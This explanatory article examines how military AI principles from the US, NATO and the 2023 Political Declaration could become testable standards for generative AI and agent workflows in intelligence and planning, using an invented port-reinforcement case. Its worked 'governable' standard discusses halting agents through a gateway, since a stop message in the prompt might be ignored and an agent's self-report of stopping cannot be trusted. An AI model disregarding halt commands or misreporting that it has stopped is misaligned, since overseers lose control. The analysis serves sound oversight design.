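# From military AI principles to working standards for generative AI and AI agents in intelligence and planning

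## The commitments and the systems they now have to cover

Principles for military artificial intelligence (AI) are public commitments by governments about how their armed forces will build and use the technology. The US Department of Defense adopted five in February 2020. NATO followed with six in 2021, and in 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration, which more than fifty states have endorsed. Officials completed all three texts before the Pentagon gave most of its staff access to language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. By 2026 the US military was using such models for everyday paperwork and building systems in which they search intelligence, draft plans and present options to commanders.

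The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and in autumn 2026 it adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its official term for AI, as MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) explains. The new term refers to the same technology.

### The three texts

The US principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, which spent 15 months on them and consulted AI experts, officials and the public. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, they apply to combat and non-combat uses alike. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomy in weapon systems, they therefore cover software that only drafts a supply plan. In slightly shortened form, they are:

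- **Responsible.** Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** The relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how people developed and operate it, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
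- **Reliable.** Each capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable.** The department designs AI to fulfil its intended function and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and keeps the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

NATO's six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Much of the wording matches the American text, but NATO added lawfulness and a clause under which "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". It also tied reliability to its own or a member's certification procedures. NATO called the principles a baseline, since some allies already had national ones, and applied them to every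 type of AI application.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy dates from a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. It is not legally binding, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023. The count was 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), and 54 by March 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The February text, reproduced in beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), calls for use "within a responsible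 human chain of command and control". The version that states later endorsed has ten measures. The policy database AGORA, in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), summarizes them as oversight, transparency, rigorous testing, safeguards, clear system functions and staff training. The summary uses the word "mandates" for some of these, which is too strong because the Declaration is not legally binding.

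Three commitments run through all of this.

| Commitment | US principles, 2020 | NATO principles, 2021 | Political Declaration, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care | The same, plus appropriate human-machine interaction | Oversight; a responsible human chain of command |
| Testing | Testing and assurance within defined uses, throughout service life | The same, plus certification procedures | Rigorous testing |
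| Accountability | Personnel remain responsible | Clear human responsibility | Accountable use within the chain of command |

Transparency and the reduction of bias also recur. Transparency matters mostly because the other commitments depend on it. Without records, nobody can check a judgment, repeat a test or find out who made a mistake.

### From classifiers to agentic workflows

The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) gives software that scans aerial imagery for targets as an example of the systems in question. This was the Pentagon's best-known AI work at the time. In *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a House subcommittee as the department's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026) recalled that Project Maven began in 2017, when analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Engineers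 built models to alert them when an object of interest appeared.

Software of this kind is a classifier. It takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a score, such as "truck, 0.91". To measure its accuracy, testers can have people label a thousand images and compare the classifier's labels with theirs. If 200 of the images contain a truck and the classifier flags 180 of those, it has found 90 per cent of the images with trucks. If it also flags 20 images without one, a tenth of its 200 alerts are false. The test does not measure performance in conditions missing from the images, such as snow or camouflage, but the task and what counts as a wrong answer are clear.

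Only indirect evidence suggests that the drafters mostly had classifiers in mind. NATO's text refers to all types of application, and the American text is just as general. But phrases such as "well-defined uses" and "intended functions" easily fit a classifier such as a truck detector. NATO's revised strategy distinguishes narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, from newer models that serve many purposes, but it keeps the six principles unchanged.

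A language model is one of those newer models. Developers train a large neural network on a great deal of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. They then train it further so that it follows instructions. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

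P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The model has no fixed list of outputs. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different plans. Nothing in the formula separates true sentences from plausible ones, although further training pushes the model towards true ones. DefenseScoop aptly described the output as "convincing but not always correct". The model can draw only on what it absorbed in training and the text in its prompt, so other software has to copy this morning's intelligence report into the prompt for the model to take account of it.

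An agent is a language model in a software loop with tools and memory. The program around the model gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a document search, a database query or a fuel calculator. The model writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit. Memory is text that the program saves and later puts back into the prompt. The model only produces text, and the program turns that text into a search, an email or a change to a database. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of steps, including every source, tool call and handover.

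For large tasks, developers group several agents under an orchestrator, which divides the task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator can be an ordinary program, which divides the work in a way its developers fixed beforehand, or an agent, which may divide the same task differently from one run to the next. An agentic workflow is a staff task that one or more agents carry out, with people at some of the steps. It is also a decision-support system if its product informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. The Pentagon presents the systems below as decision-support systems.

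A workflow like this is harder to define and evaluate than a truck detector. The user decides what it is used for when typing the request. Its output may be a ten-page plan with no single right answer, and a mistake in one step becomes part of the input to the next. Even "the system" is hard to define, because the same model will behave differently with other instructions, tools or data.

### What the Pentagon is using and building

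GenAI.mil is the department's platform for commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. A week later, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had not yet issued comprehensive guides or provided formal training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on 1 September that military versions of ChatGPT and Grok were joining the platform.

The platform has grown very fast, though officials' figures need care. About 80,000 people in the department used AI before the launch. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed a million unique users after two months, and Stanley told Congress in May that there were over 1.2 million. On 12 June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said one and a half million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Eleven days later Stanley's office reported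 in a release (CDAO, 2026) that over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil since its launch. Both statements can be true only if nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform used it daily, so Michael was probably giving a cumulative total. By 23 September Stanley was claiming up to 2 million users a week, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported, although the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, presents that maximum as a minimum. None of these figures distinguishes planning work from routine tasks such as editing emails.

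The number of agents is the harder figure to reconcile with the old principles. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* offered all three million personnel a tool for building agents that carry out multi-step tasks, without writing code, and sharing them with their teams. Stanley counted over 60,000 agents in May. The June release gave a figure of hundreds of thousands, so either the number grew very quickly in six weeks or the agents were counted differently. If each capability is to have explicit, well-defined uses, someone has to define them for each of these agents, and often that is the person who has just built it.

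Some of them evidently save time. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, head of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. His team built it with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, so this is the builder's own account, and it covers speed but not the quality of the work. Michael placed GenAI.mil's first model on unclassified networks, which keeps it away from most intelligence work, but The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon was bringing AI models onto highly classified networks too.

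Agent Network is much closer to operations. The Department of War announced it on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" under its January 2026 AI strategy. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Stanley's office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The project builds on command-and-control work by Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, and on orchestration software from a newer firm, Lumbra.

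The release repeats the three commitments almost in order. Commanders "remain in charge of every decision" and the network does not select or strike targets on its own. The department will subject the network to rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight. The network is to come with "speed and accountability". The release does not specify how anyone would check these things, for example how long a commander has to consider an option that arrived in seconds. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

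The setting is already operational. Stanley testified in May that the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 project, had more than 50,000 users. According to the same testimony, Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced the planning project, Thunderforge, in March 2025, with Scale AI as the main contractor. The design combined language models, simulations and wargames, with Microsoft supplying models and Anduril its software for merging sensor data (Defense One, 2025). The Indo-Pacific and European commands were to use it first, to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments. Wider use would follow if the technology met expectations (DefenseScoop, 2025).

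Its progress is harder to judge. In January 2026, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, by Tadross and Jonker (2026) of Scale AI, still described turning "the prototype systems of today" into a permanent part of the arsenal. It used the future tense for specialised agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions. By autumn, a sponsored Scale AI page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, was promising "real-world results" from both commands. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest of 6 October, cites the trade outlet Breaking Defense as reporting that the technology is deployed at both commands. The digest adds that a "leading defense research organization" found planning teams 36 per cent faster at mission analysis, with output at least as good as that of control groups.

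The digest is probably not independent confirmation, because it gives the same percentage, describes the same Scale AI publication and does not name the research organisation. A controlled comparison would be valuable evidence if the researchers published the tasks, the number of teams and how they scored quality. Until then, the safest description of Thunderforge is a planning system that, according to its contractor, two commands have used with good results.

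### Reinforcing a port in 96 hours

The promises are easier to examine against a concrete piece of staff work. The case below is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with a two-person team that had specialised AI agents for parts of the same planning step. In July 2026, the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reported that COA-GPT, a generative tool for producing and comparing options, was at a large exercise in California.

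A joint staff has to reinforce a friendly port within 96 hours. A planning officer types a request for three courses of action, which are alternative plans that a staff prepares for its commander. The officer includes the available units, the deadline and the commander's limits on risk.

The orchestrator, here a language model run in a loop, first searches the staff's document store for intelligence. It pulls about forty reports on the port, the routes and nearby hostile forces into its prompt and writes a two-page summary with a reference for each claim. It then sends the summary to three other agents, each with its own task and tools.

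The supply agent queries the databases for ships, transport aircraft and fuel, enters the results into a transport calculator and returns a load plan with arrival times. The strike agent drafts ways to use the available aircraft to suppress the threats in the summary, mainly a missile battery on the coast. The third agent plans intelligence collection. It lists what the summary leaves uncertain (whether the main quay is intact, whether the battery has moved) and drafts a schedule of drone flights and satellite passes to find out.

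When the drafts come back, the orchestrator finds that the supply and strike plans both need the same two tanker aircraft between hours 30 and 36. It returns the conflict to the supply agent, which moves the airlift six hours later in its second draft. The orchestrator then merges the drafts into three courses of action. The first brings the whole force by sea and finishes at hour 90. The second flies in a light force by hour 48 and leaves the heavy equipment behind. The third flies in the light force and sends the heavy equipment after it by sea, with everything in place by hour 84. A table compares the three on time, fuel and exposure to attack, and the orchestrator ranks the third highest.

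Two officers review the product. They open the reports behind the summary's main claims, check the load plan against what they know of the port, and correct an outdated unit name. The officer in charge of collection approves the drone flights. The commander hears all three options, asks why the sea route passes so close to the battery, and chooses the third. Until then the agents have only searched, calculated and drafted. The orders to ships, aircraft and sensors go out under people's names. The software saves the trajectory: the forty reports, every query, the messages to the three agents, the disagreement over the tankers, and each draft.

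## What separates a principle from a standard

A principle is a general commitment that leaves open how anyone would check it. For example, a supplier, a tester and a commander can all agree that an AI system should be "governable", but the supplier may mean that the program has an off switch, and the commander that somebody on the staff will notice when to use it. A standard specifies requirements, the criteria for meeting them, a way of checking and a named body that decides whether they have been met.

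CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the five American principles "not sufficient" for putting responsible AI into practice, and treated shared definitions as groundwork. Kim Crider, a retired major general working for the consulting firm Deloitte, made a similar point to the trade outlet FedScoop in June 2022 and asked for testing standards and accountability checks. The Pentagon had just published its plan for applying the principles. The plan's desired end state was "trust", a word it used dozens of times without clearly defining it. Jane Pinelis, then the Pentagon's chief of AI assurance, told FedScoop that her field preferred "justified confidence", which rests on tests and measurements. She still used "trust", partly to refer to whether soldiers will use a system. Use is easier to measure, but soldiers can also rely on a bad system.

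### From commitment to decision

A chain of seven links runs from a principle to a decision about a particular system. The principle states the commitment. A policy makes it the duty of particular people or offices. A requirement states what one system or its users must do, specifically enough that someone can judge whether it has been met. The acceptance criterion is the measured value or observed behaviour at which the requirement counts as met. A test produces the measurements under stated conditions, and the evidence is the record of that test. An official called the fielding authority uses that record to decide whether the system may go into operational use.

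Each link from principle to standard serves a purpose that the others cannot. Without a policy, no office is responsible for the principle, and each can assume that another is handling it.

Missing requirements are a fairly common problem in government purchasing. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found cases in which industry brought AI products to agencies "in the absence of specific AI requirements". An agency in that position can still test the product, but only against the supplier's description or whatever the testers happen to think of.

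Suppose a headquarters has a requirement but no acceptance criterion. Its testers check the references in the two-page intelligence summary from the port case and find that 93 per cent support the claims they are cited for. Because nobody agreed beforehand what percentage would be enough, staff officers will probably judge the result according to whether they want the tool.

Without a test, the claim that a system meets a criterion rests on its design documents. These may describe a stop button correctly but omit that it stops only the orchestrator and not the three agents the orchestrator started. If testers keep no evidence, nobody can re-examine the result after an accident or compare it with a newer model's.

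Evidence also loses much of its value when organisations disagree about what evidence counts. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, gives the example of software that the Air Force has certified for monitoring aircraft engines and that the Navy wants to adapt for ship turbines. The Navy's testers would not have to accept the Air Force's evidence or even read it. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, accepts that the two uses need different tests, but objects that the services have no joint rule on sample sizes, valid methods or acceptable risk.

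The decision is the easiest link to overlook, because software can enter service without one. For example, a planning staff might try a tool in an exercise, find it convenient and keep using it. Even if the test report was excellent, nobody would have had to read it before the tool became routine.

### "Governable", worked through

The American text of this principle includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The table turns that phrase into a standard for the staff reinforcing the port. The headquarters is fictional and every number is illustrative.

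| Link | Content for the port-planning workflow |
| --- | --- |
| Principle | The department can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. |
| Policy | The headquarters runs agents only in workflows that a person on duty can halt. |
| Requirement | The watch officer, whose name is on the duty roster, can halt every running agent in the workflow within 10 seconds, without asking anyone. |
| Acceptance criterion | In 300 trials out of 300, no agent calls a model, uses a tool or sends a message later than 10 seconds after the command. |
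| Test | A team that did not build the workflow runs the port task on a copy with simulated databases and halts it at random and at awkward moments. |
| Evidence | Software versions, the agents running at each halt, times from an independent log, and every failed trial. |
| Decision | The chief of staff, as fielding authority, signs an approval, a restriction or a refusal. |

The words "halt" and "every" need the most clarification. To halt an agent, the program around the model must stop calling the model and stop running the tools it requests. A fuel calculation that is already running can finish harmlessly if its result isn't used. But a half-finished change to the tanker schedule could leave an aircraft assigned to two missions, so the requirement must state whether the software completes or undoes such a change.

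"Every" is harder because the orchestrator in the port case may start a second supply agent in one run and not in the next, so a list of agents that the developers drew up in advance will sometimes be wrong. The software needs a live register of agents and a single gateway through which they all reach their models and tools, so that the watch officer's command can close the gateway. Sending each agent a message to stop would be much weaker, because the message would be just more text in the prompt and the model might finish the task first.

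The team uses this analysis to choose awkward moments for the test. It gives the command during a long transport calculation, just after the orchestrator has started another agent, and while the connection to the collection agent is down. After each halt, the team watches for two more minutes in case anything restarts. A script can give the command in most trials, but the requirement is about an officer, so watch officers should give it in some, including at night and from a backup desk. The team takes the times from the gateway's log because an agent's own report that it has stopped is only generated text.

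The test uses 300 trials because a workflow that fails once in a hundred halts would pass it less than 5 per cent of the time. If each halt has a probability p of failing, and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.049 when p = 0.01 and n = 300. Thirty clean trials would only rule out a failure rate of about 10 per cent with similar confidence. Neither calculation covers conditions that the team never tried, such as a halt in which the gateway itself has crashed.

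If one trial fails, the workflow has not met the criterion. The developers repair it and the team runs all 300 trials again, keeping the failed series in the record. The test leader signs the results and the chief of staff signs the decision. These roles should be held by different people because the chief of staff has to reinforce a port and therefore has a strong incentive to approve the tool.

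Even a perfect score would not show that the workflow is governable, because the principle also covers the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". Halting the agents in two seconds achieves little if nobody has noticed that the collection agent is requesting flights over the wrong harbour. Detection therefore needs its own requirement, and so does recall, because halting the agents does not remove a faulty load plan from the commander's slides. One principle usually needs several requirements, and there is a real danger that a headquarters will test only the easiest and report the whole principle as satisfied.

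### Duties without pass marks

The main American documents mostly go no further than policy. In a May 2021 memo, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed its five principles and added six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out, which cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. Two of the tenets come closer to standards. Under warfighter trust, the department is to set up a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback. Under requirements validation, officials are to "incorporate RAI" (responsible AI) "into all applicable AI requirements". That leaves officials to write the requirements, since the memo itself contains none for how a system should behave.

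It does contain deadlines for offices. The military services and other bodies had 14 days to name their members of a Responsible AI Working Council, and the council had 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to produce a final implementation plan. The department released the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, about eight months after that deadline, in June 2022, though an internal version may have existed sooner. Readers can see the delay only because the deadline was specific.

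FedScoop reported at the time that the 47-page pathway gives each tenet goals, lines of work, responsible offices and estimated dates. By April 2026 the department had yet to complete 29 of its 64 efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). An effort counts as complete when an office has done its task, so even if all 64 were complete, a commander would still not know whether a particular set of agents stops on command.

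Language models became a separate concern in August 2023, when the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima under the chief digital and AI officer (CDAO). Under its founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the task force was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the use of generative AI across the department. But its formal powers were limited to offering guidance and making recommendations for "the relevant policy-making bodies to address", so any binding requirement would have had to come from elsewhere.

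The task force closed in December 2024. According to CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, a successor unit took over the areas of use the task force had identified, including decision support, operational planning and intelligence activities. The list helps in choosing where to run pilots, but "operational planning" is far too broad to be one of the "explicit, well-defined uses" that the principle of reliability calls for. A tester would need something closer to "drafts load plans for up to 5,000 troops from these three databases".

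In the same month the department published a toolkit for generative AI to go with an internal memo, *Guidelines & Guardrails for Governance of Generative AI*. The memo gave the department's components guidance on handling the technology's risks, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The toolkit takes project leaders through each stage of a product's life with questions, assessments and 33 tools that an earlier, general version lacked. One assessment, a prescreening guide, helps users work out whether generative AI is the right technology for their need.

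It makes sense to ask that question first. In the port case, a language model is useful for reading forty reports, but ordinary optimisation software may be better at loading ships and would give the same answer if run twice. A project leader who works through the guide might remove an agent before anyone has to test it.

It is less clear whether anyone has to act on the answers. Radha Plumb, then the CDAO, spoke of translating "our rules into a tool kit", but the announcement describes the toolkit as "a technical resource". A rule would require someone to act when a project leader gives a worrying answer, whereas a technical resource lets the project leader note the problem and continue. The announcement does not mention any official who could prevent that.

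The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (June 2024) is much more specific. Under this guidance, users should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" and label documents they made with such tools. Developers should record the sources and versions of training data and test tools in a controlled environment to ensure that they "operate as expected". The tests should account for the fact that the same prompt can produce different outputs.

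The word "expected" is vague. A summariser that gets one reference in twenty wrong is operating as expected if its developer expected that error rate, even though the planning officer who relies on it may have expected no errors. The guidance does not specify whose expectation counts, how many runs are enough, or who looks at the results before soldiers start using the tool.

On data security, by contrast, the same document has most of the chain, setting out when to seek approval, what evidence to submit and who decides. Commands that want to use government data to build or retrain a model on commercial networks should seek approval from the Army's chief information officer. They submit a description of the tool, a data plan, integration details, a list of outside suppliers and a cybersecurity strategy. The Army could presumably have asked for test results in the same submission. For data,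 it could build on its established rules for networks and classified information, but no comparable rules existed for judging whether a generated plan is good.

### Roles, risk levels and approvals in Britain

Britain goes considerably further with the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), published as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Its examples of what is in scope include tools for developing courses of action and planning logistics, and these cover nearly everything the port agents do. Common office tools are out of scope if the material they produce carries low risk. A planner who drafts a course of action in a general-purpose chatbot would therefore have a weak case for exempting it as an office tool.

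Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who has to ensure that suitable assurance is in place for every AI project in that organisation. Its executive board must send a statement of AI ethical assurance to the ministry's second most senior civil servant every year, with evidence that an auditor could check. Every use of AI also needs a risk rating, which combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. The rating determines who approves:

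| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
| --- | --- |
| Critical or severe | Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example the joint committees for requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |

Other clauses require teams to define performance targets for the context in which they will use the AI and to show, with a confidence that matches the risk of failure, that the AI meets them. Verification must include boundary conditions and realistic edge cases. When a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

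The directive gives no figure like "10 seconds", and it could hardly give one, since it covers everything from personnel software to autonomous vehicles. It requires each project to produce its own numbers and makes particular people answerable for them. A project that did this for the port workflow would produce a table much like the one for "governable".

A project could get through without adequate scrutiny in three places. The first is the risk rating, which is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. Before anyone has tested the halt button, a team could count it as a working control, rate the risk "moderate" instead of "major", and get approval at a lower level. Running the halt test before giving the rating would be safer.

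Another is the choice of verbs. Performance targets are a "must", but the general clause, that all requirements come with a method of demonstration and "meaningful measures of acceptable performance", is only a "should". The last is tailoring. The ministry accepts that some AI cannot meet some of the requirements, and lets a project depart from them if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note goes further, describing the directive as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. This is candid and probably unavoidable in a first edition, but a project that has only planned "a route to compliance" does not yet meet the requirements.

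### What still applies in late 2026

The American principles and tenets remain in place. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) describes both as adopted, alongside a newer strategy that puts speed first. Their legal weight is modest. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's October 2026 audit of how far projects follow the tenets, called the 2021 document a memo and "not a department instruction". The pathway is also still running, in that the auditors were counting its unfinished efforts this year.

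Task Force Lima no longer exists, but the CDAO still offers the task force's toolkit for download on its page about the successor unit. That page uses the abbreviation "DoW", so somebody edited it after the department took its new name in late 2025. Because the CDAO still distributes the toolkit, it presumably regards the underlying memo as current, though this is an inference.

The Army's guidance has no expiry date and stays in effect until the Army replaces it, rescinds it or absorbs it into a regulation. The chief information officer's staff were to review it by 1 October each year, and three of those deadlines have passed. It probably still applies, perhaps in a revised form. JSP 936 has no expiry date either, but the ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so the November 2024 edition is due for review by November 2026.

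The American documents also bind less firmly than they did in 2024, even while they remain in force. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", as Courtney recounts. The tenets, the pathway, the toolkit and the Army guidance are all non-statutory, so the board could waive their requirements. Congress has meanwhile legislated for a firmer, department-wide framework with performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 required a team to begin work on it by June 2026.

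### Do fixed standards date too quickly?

The best argument against writing detailed standards is the pace set by Hegseth's January memo, which requires the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. Courtney says approving software for a military network usually takes three to six months or longer. If a new model arrives every few months, a standard written around one model's behavior could be obsolete before the first system passes it. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

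The Army's guidance shows that the worry about guidance becoming outdated is reasonable. In June 2024 it defined generative AI as systems that create content, and called for users to be "able to accept or reject the output". This works well for a chatbot but poorly for an agent, which may have queried a database or sent a message before any user sees an output to reject. Agents became available to the whole department less than two years later.

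The description of the technology became outdated, but the duty to test before use is no less sensible for agents. The usual reply to the objection is that a standard can fix the method and the person who decides, and leave the thresholds to be set for each use. The halt requirement fits that pattern. It does not mention any model, so when a supplier delivers a new one, the team installs it and runs the 300 trials again. That might take a day with several copies of the workflow running at once.

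The choice of unit also matters. Suppose the four agents in the port case together make two tool calls a second. In the 10 seconds allowed for a halt to take full effect, they can make 20 calls. If a faster model raises the rate to 20 calls a second, the same 10-second limit allows 200. A limit of "no more than 20 tool calls after the command" would not have loosened. Some standards that seem to become outdated quickly probably just have their limits in the wrong units.

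JSP 936 offers another kind of self-adjusting threshold. Where AI replaces human planning, the team may argue that the risk is no greater than when people did the work. The directive does not need to specify a figure, and the comparison still applies if the model changes. However, the headquarters would first need to know how often its own planners produce a faulty load plan, and if it has never measured this, it has no baseline.

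Leaving thresholds to each use has the drawback Courtney complains of. Each service's testers already choose their own, and other services don't presume that the resulting certificate is valid. Managers of a programme under pressure can also choose a threshold that they know it will pass. The reply therefore works only if the method requires someone other than the developer to set thresholds in writing before the test, with reasons that another service can read. These requirements don't depend on which model is in use.

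The reply also doesn't work equally well for every requirement. A script can repeat a halt test overnight, but experienced planners have to judge whether a new model's courses of action are sound. They would need to read dozens of them, compare them with human work and argue about the differences, which could easily take longer than 30 days. A headquarters can then either put the new model into service on the old model's evidence or keep the old model until the planners have finished. A standard with a named fielding authority at least requires one official to choose between these options and sign the decision.

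## Human judgment over analysis and plans

The most detailed American rule on human judgment covers weapons and predates the AI principles. Directive 3000.09 requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first edition in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and kept the phrase.

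The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new edition seems to have become public since the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the one to read.

### Does the rule reach a planning tool?

The 2023 directive applies to weapon systems, and its list of exclusions ends with a new item, "systems that are not weapon systems". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded cyberspace systems, unarmed platforms, mines and a few other things, but not non-weapons in general. The new item may have been meant only to state the obvious, but anyone who wants to keep a planning tool outside the directive can now cite it.

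Much then depends on what counts as a weapon system. The directive uses the definition in the department's dictionary of military terms, which has long been one or more weapons with all the related equipment, services and personnel they need. A lawyer could read "related equipment" to include software that proposes targets. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system gives this reading some support, because it lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among its examples of automated functions. But these are functions of a weapon system, so the definition doesn't settle whether the software is part of one.

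In the port case, the directive clearly doesn't cover the supply agent or the collection agent, which schedules unarmed drones and satellites. Lawyers could argue either way about the strike agent, which drafts attacks on the missile battery but leaves crewed aircraft to carry them out. On most readings, the directive doesn't cover the orchestrator, although the strike agent relies on a summary the orchestrator wrote. If that summary gives the wrong location for the battery, aircraft may bomb the wrong place.

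The phrase "over the use of force" narrows the rule further. A commander can think hard about whether to attack the battery without knowing that the orchestrator left out the only report that the battery had moved.

Opinions differ on how far the directive should extend. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear where agents that propose courses of action fall. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a system using AI only for intelligence analysis is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence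 Agency goes further. He wants the directive's standards to be the baseline for accrediting the most advanced models "in any mission-critical capacity", which would probably include the supply agent.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover planning.

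Extending it would impose concrete requirements. Semi-autonomous weapon systems need realistic testing, certified operator training and an interface that trained operators readily understand. But they are exempt from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need. In that review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff verify before fielding that the training and interfaces have been shown to allow appropriate judgment.

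Even that review has no acceptance criterion, because the directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the current edition for repeating the phrase without clarifying it. According to Just Security, American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. That is a fair reason not to set one level in a directive that covers so many weapons. But each programme is left to decide what "appropriate" means for its own system, and the directive does not clearly require anyone to record that decision.

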